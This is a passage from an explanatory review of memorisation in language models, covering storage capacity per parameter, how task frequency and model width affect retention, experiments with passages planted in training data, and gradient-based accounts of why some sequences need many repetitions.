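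The second test also comes closest to looking for where a single passage is stored. With the best method, switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7 per cent of the target passage's tokens, but also damaged other memorised passages. Superposition could cause this damage, but so could neurons that help to retrieve many passages. The curvature edit can't settle the question either, because it removes many low-curvature components at once and doesn't test whether each passage has its own direction.

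## Capacity, repetition and forgetting in language models

To find out why a model stores one passage and not another, researchers have measured how much a model can hold and have planted texts in its training data to see which ones it retains. They cannot learn this by editing a finished model.

### Bits per parameter

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide the information in a model into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that generated the data, such as the grammar of English, and unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset.

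Both parts can be expressed in bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to specify, and one that it predicts with certainty takes none. Suppose a 20-token sentence ends with a phone number. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying the sentence by uniform guessing takes about 15.6 bits per token, or 312 in total. A model trained on English text that doesn't include the sentence might need 60 bits, mostly for the digits, and a model trained on the sentence might need only 20. Generalisation then accounts for 252 bits and memorisation for 40. Like the counterfactual definition, this method depends on a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the sentence.

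Random data avoid this problem, because every bit the model saves on them is memorised. Song and Ye, who adapted the method for small transformers, trained them on random answers, each drawn from V possibilities, and calculated

stored bits = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly scores zero and certainty scores log₂ V per answer. The highest total that a model reaches on training sets of different sizes is its capacity.

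Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits per parameter in their networks. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier estimates for facts of 2 bits per parameter if the model is trained on each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit if it is trained on each fact 100 times. Capacity in this sense therefore depends on training as well as size.

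Morris and colleagues also trained models on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until they reached capacity, then unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise. The 2025 abstract calls this turning point the start of "grokking", but the later conference version does not. Grokking usually means delayed generalisation within one training run, whereas this change appears across models trained on different amounts of data.

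Large language models are far beyond the turning point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or less than 0.06 bits for each token in a 500-billion-token training set. Such models still reproduce some passages verbatim, so filling a model's capacity does not end memorisation.

### Full capacity and recurring features

On the capacity account, a model begins to generalise when it runs out of room to store examples. In Jermyn's toy networks, generalisation began when each feature had occurred about ten times.

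Song and Ye found that networks large enough to store every training answer can still generalise without delay, which counts against the simplest version of the capacity account. Their training set for division modulo 113 has 6,328 examples, and random answers to that many questions would contain about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to store them. The smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test answers right were slightly smaller than this, so they had learned something more compact than a table of answers. However, a network that has learned the exact rule for division gains no accuracy by storing answers. With text, a network can always gain something by storing more, so capacity may matter more there.

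The two accounts may describe separate limits, with capacity determining when storing examples stops working and recurrence determining when features become worth representing. The toy network has 30,000 weights and biases, which could hold 108,000 bits at 3.6 bits each. Recording which ten of an example's 10,000 inputs are active takes about 111 bits, so the network could store roughly 1,000 examples. The polygons broke up at about 700 examples in the original networks and 100 in Jermyn's, well before features appeared in either. This comparison is rough because the 3.6 figure comes from a very different kind of network. Still, two separate limits would explain why the toy network has a disordered range between storing examples and representing features.

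In ordinary text, many features probably recur often enough to be useful before the model runs out of capacity to memorise. The word "because", for example, occurs far more than ten times even in a dataset too small to fill a small model. When capacity runs out, the model can immediately rely on thousands of such features. One could test whether capacity and repetition both matter by training models on artificial text in which every word is rare. If they do, there should be a range of dataset sizes in which the models neither memorise nor generalise well.

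### Competition between frequent and rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, treat capacity and frequency as parts of one competition. They analysed a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks using N shared hidden features, and proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × the feature's contribution to that task

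Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its contribution multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth overall. A network with room for four features therefore learns only the common task, while one with room for five also starts to learn the rare task.

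Capacity determines how many features the network keeps, and frequency helps determine which ones. Jermyn's rule for repeated examples compares savings in much the same way. But the features in this model are at right angles to each other, and a network with N hidden dimensions keeps exactly N of them, so the theorem can't show whether a network would pack rare features into superposition.

A rare feature is also easy to lose. When a small network trains on a batch from a rare task, it moves towards that task's features, but updates from frequent tasks undo the change before the next such batch arrives. A wide network already represents what the frequent tasks need, so their updates are weak and the network keeps more of what it learned from the rare task.

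Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for a number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Longer gaps impaired learning in networks of every width, but much more in narrow ones.

They also inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the training data of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which they kept for testing. When the tasks were rare in the training data, only the larger models learned them. These models did well on the test examples, which showed that they had learned more than the training examples. On the comparison task, inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave worse results than inserting one example in every batch.

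The gradients supported the explanation. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction the task required, in the neurons most involved in comparison. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the billion-parameter model it was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

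These results add a condition to the recurrence hypothesis. The toy networks processed the whole training set at every step, so they could not forget a feature between its occurrences. A language model processes only a small part of its data at each step, so ten occurrences of a feature help only if some trace of the earlier ones lasts until the later ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that memorisation can help a model to generalise, because a model that retains examples for longer can combine what they have in common.

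### Planted passages

Language models can also forget passages they have memorised. To study this, Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. They inserted 0 to 256 copies of book passages, biographies and test questions into this text, choosing the number at random, so differences between texts with many copies and texts with few are unlikely to come from some texts being easier to learn.

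When passages were repeated the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The larger corpus makes each passage a smaller share of the training data and lengthens the gaps between its copies. A lack of storage space can't explain the difference, because all the inserted copies came to only 80 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger model could hold about 360 bits for each of those tokens.

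In separate runs with the smaller model, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during one part of training. The final model had not memorised the texts when all the copies appeared in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model forgot much of what it learned from individual batches. Including test questions four times in its training data inflated its score on them by only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points when they were included 144 times.

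Forgetting may not fully explain the effect of timing, because models also get better at memorising as they train. In 2024, Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia models saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, with new passages inserted. After the same number of repetitions, the later versions had memorised longer stretches, even of passages whose tokens had been shuffled. A model is therefore better at storing a passage that appears near the end of training, and also has less time to forget it.

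The Hubble models could also use some memorised texts more flexibly than others. A model that had seen various paraphrases of a biography could supply the person's details when given new prompts, so it had stored more than a fixed string. But a model that had memorised questions from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, did worse on them in a new format than on questions it had never seen. This kind of memorisation is closer to a data-point feature in the strict sense.

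### Recitation, recollection and reconstruction

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* divides the text that Pythia models can continue word for word into three groups:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences, prayers and the standard text of web pages.
- **Reconstruction** covers sequences that repeat or count upwards, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
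- **Recollection** covers everything else, so it consists of sequences with few copies and no such pattern.

A model can reconstruct a document without a data-point feature. In the example above, it can use one general mechanism to count and another to copy the punctuation, and both are useful in texts it has never seen. The document's counterfactual memorisation score would therefore be close to zero.

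Liu and colleagues found such cases among the sequences they had deleted from the training data. Their new model still continued a list of dates from Saturday, December 20 to the following Friday, and an alphabetical index from J to V. It also completed a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Those names can't be worked out by counting, so the model must have learned them from other documents. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a different model, it completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences without having seen them word for word.

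Recitation is the largest group in Pythia models of every size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.5 per cent of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of reconstruction barely changes with model size, so even the smallest model must have learned simple counting and repetition. Separating the groups also helps to predict memorisation. Within the recollection group, extra copies make memorisation more likely, but copies beyond about the fifth make little difference.

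That last result seems to conflict with results from the Hubble models, which often needed more than five copies to memorise a text. But the paper counts copies of windows of only 32 tokens in natural data, where texts with many exact copies often have many near-copies as well. The threshold of six is a convenient one for Pythia and need not apply to other models.

Recollection looks like the best evidence for data-point features, since the model has seen the text only a few times and cannot derive it from a simple pattern. However, the group contains whatever the other two definitions leave out, and many of its sequences are legal or religious texts that differ slightly from common versions.

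Huang and colleagues examined the rarest sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters seemed to have memorised. They classed 54 per cent as templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt and 21 per cent as variants of other texts. The rest followed a numerical or repeating pattern, or combined common patterns. The model could already produce some of the sequences before they appeared in its training, so it had not memorised them.

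They also tested the effect of a single exposure by inserting new passages into one batch. With batches of 128 examples, the model then reproduced at best about 12 tokens of a normal passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches, such as the 1,024 examples used in Pythia's original training, weakened the effect. Models of this size are therefore very unlikely to recall a long, arbitrary passage after one exposure, though a few exposures may be enough for some texts.

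### Updates that reinforce or erase a passage

Eichin and colleagues asked why some passages need many copies and others only a few. They divided the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from the passage itself, the other texts in the batch and weight decay. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

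Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. The update improves the model's prediction of the passage when alignment is positive and worsens it when alignment is negative.

Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2. Training on the passage contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers its loss by 0.007. The other texts contribute an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of −0.05, which raises its loss by 0.01. The passage's loss therefore rises by 0.003, although the model has just seen it. A large update that conflicts only slightly with a passage can outweigh a smaller, much better aligned update from the passage itself.

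In Pythia-1B, alignment with a passage's own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised. Both directions come from the same text, but the values are below 1 because the optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

From about step 256, training on other texts increasingly worked against the recited sequences, but its average alignment with recollected and unmemorised sequences stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need repetition because training on other texts keeps erasing them, while recollected sequences occupy directions that other texts rarely disturb.

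However, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. When the loss on a passage is stable, the updates that lower it and those that raise it must roughly balance over time. If a passage has hundreds of copies, training on them frequently lowers its loss, so something else must be raising it. A passage with two copies is rarely trained on, so its loss can be stable only if the other texts hardly affect it. Repetition may therefore partly cause the pattern in the data. There is also a selection effect, since a rare passage that the other texts had erased would not count as memorised at the end.

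A data-point feature with a private direction should have near-zero alignment, but the unmemorised sequences also have near-zero alignment, so it is weak evidence for such a feature. An average near zero can also hide conflicts that are offset by positive alignments.

Memorisation began within the first 1 per cent of training. The loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on the comparison groups by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was correct for more than 80 per cent of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the rate for the others. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time, so memorising and learning grammar happened in parallel. This is consistent with the capacity account, which compares datasets of different sizes rather than stages of one training run.

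Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 sequences in each of four groups: recited, recollected, unmemorised with many copies, and unmemorised with few copies. At step 10,000, a simple classifier distinguished memorised from unmemorised sequences with 84.4 per cent accuracy using the loss alone and 90.6 per cent using both the loss and the decomposition, a difference of eight sequences out of 128.

Eichin and colleagues also simulated the updates, by inserting each sequence into a batch at saved points in training. They left out the optimiser's momentum and estimated another part of its state, because the Pythia releases include neither. The alignments therefore show the effect a passage would probably have had at each point, not the effect of its actual occurrences in training.

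### Limits of observing trained models

Most evidence on memorisation in large models comes from studying finished models, not from experiments that vary their training. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that extraction rises with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies in the training data and of prompt length. Chen and colleagues found a similar relationship with size in six model families, but the share of memorised sequences differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. At the same model size, OLMo 3 had a larger training corpus than OLMo 2 and memorised a smaller share of sequences, as expected from dilution. But its data also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of corpus size.

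Repetition and simplicity are just as hard to separate. People copy software licences and prayers very often, and both are full of predictable phrases. When a model reproduces one, we can't tell from observation alone how much each factor contributed. Chen and colleagues also found memorised sequences made of rare tokens and unmemorised ones made of common tokens, so token frequency is only part of the explanation.

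Observational studies can also miss an effect entirely. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* cites an earlier finding that a sequence's position in Pythia's training data did not affect whether the model memorised it. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues found a large effect of timing when they put all the copies of a text in one quarter of the training data, which would rarely happen by chance. The two results are compatible because copies of a frequently repeated text are normally spread throughout training, so the position of any one copy matters little.

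Even a randomised experiment shows only how many copies of a passage a model needs to memorise it, not how the model represents the passage. Huang and colleagues came closer to showing this with pairs of models trained identically except for the inserted passages. They copied internal activations from the model that had memorised a passage into the one that had not. This often made the second model produce the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never the next four.

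So no single copied state contained the whole passage. This counts against a data-point feature that retrieves an entire text at once, but it is compatible with the simpler mechanism Olah imagined, in which a feature recognises one exact sequence of preceding tokens and predicts only the next token. A long passage would then need many such features.
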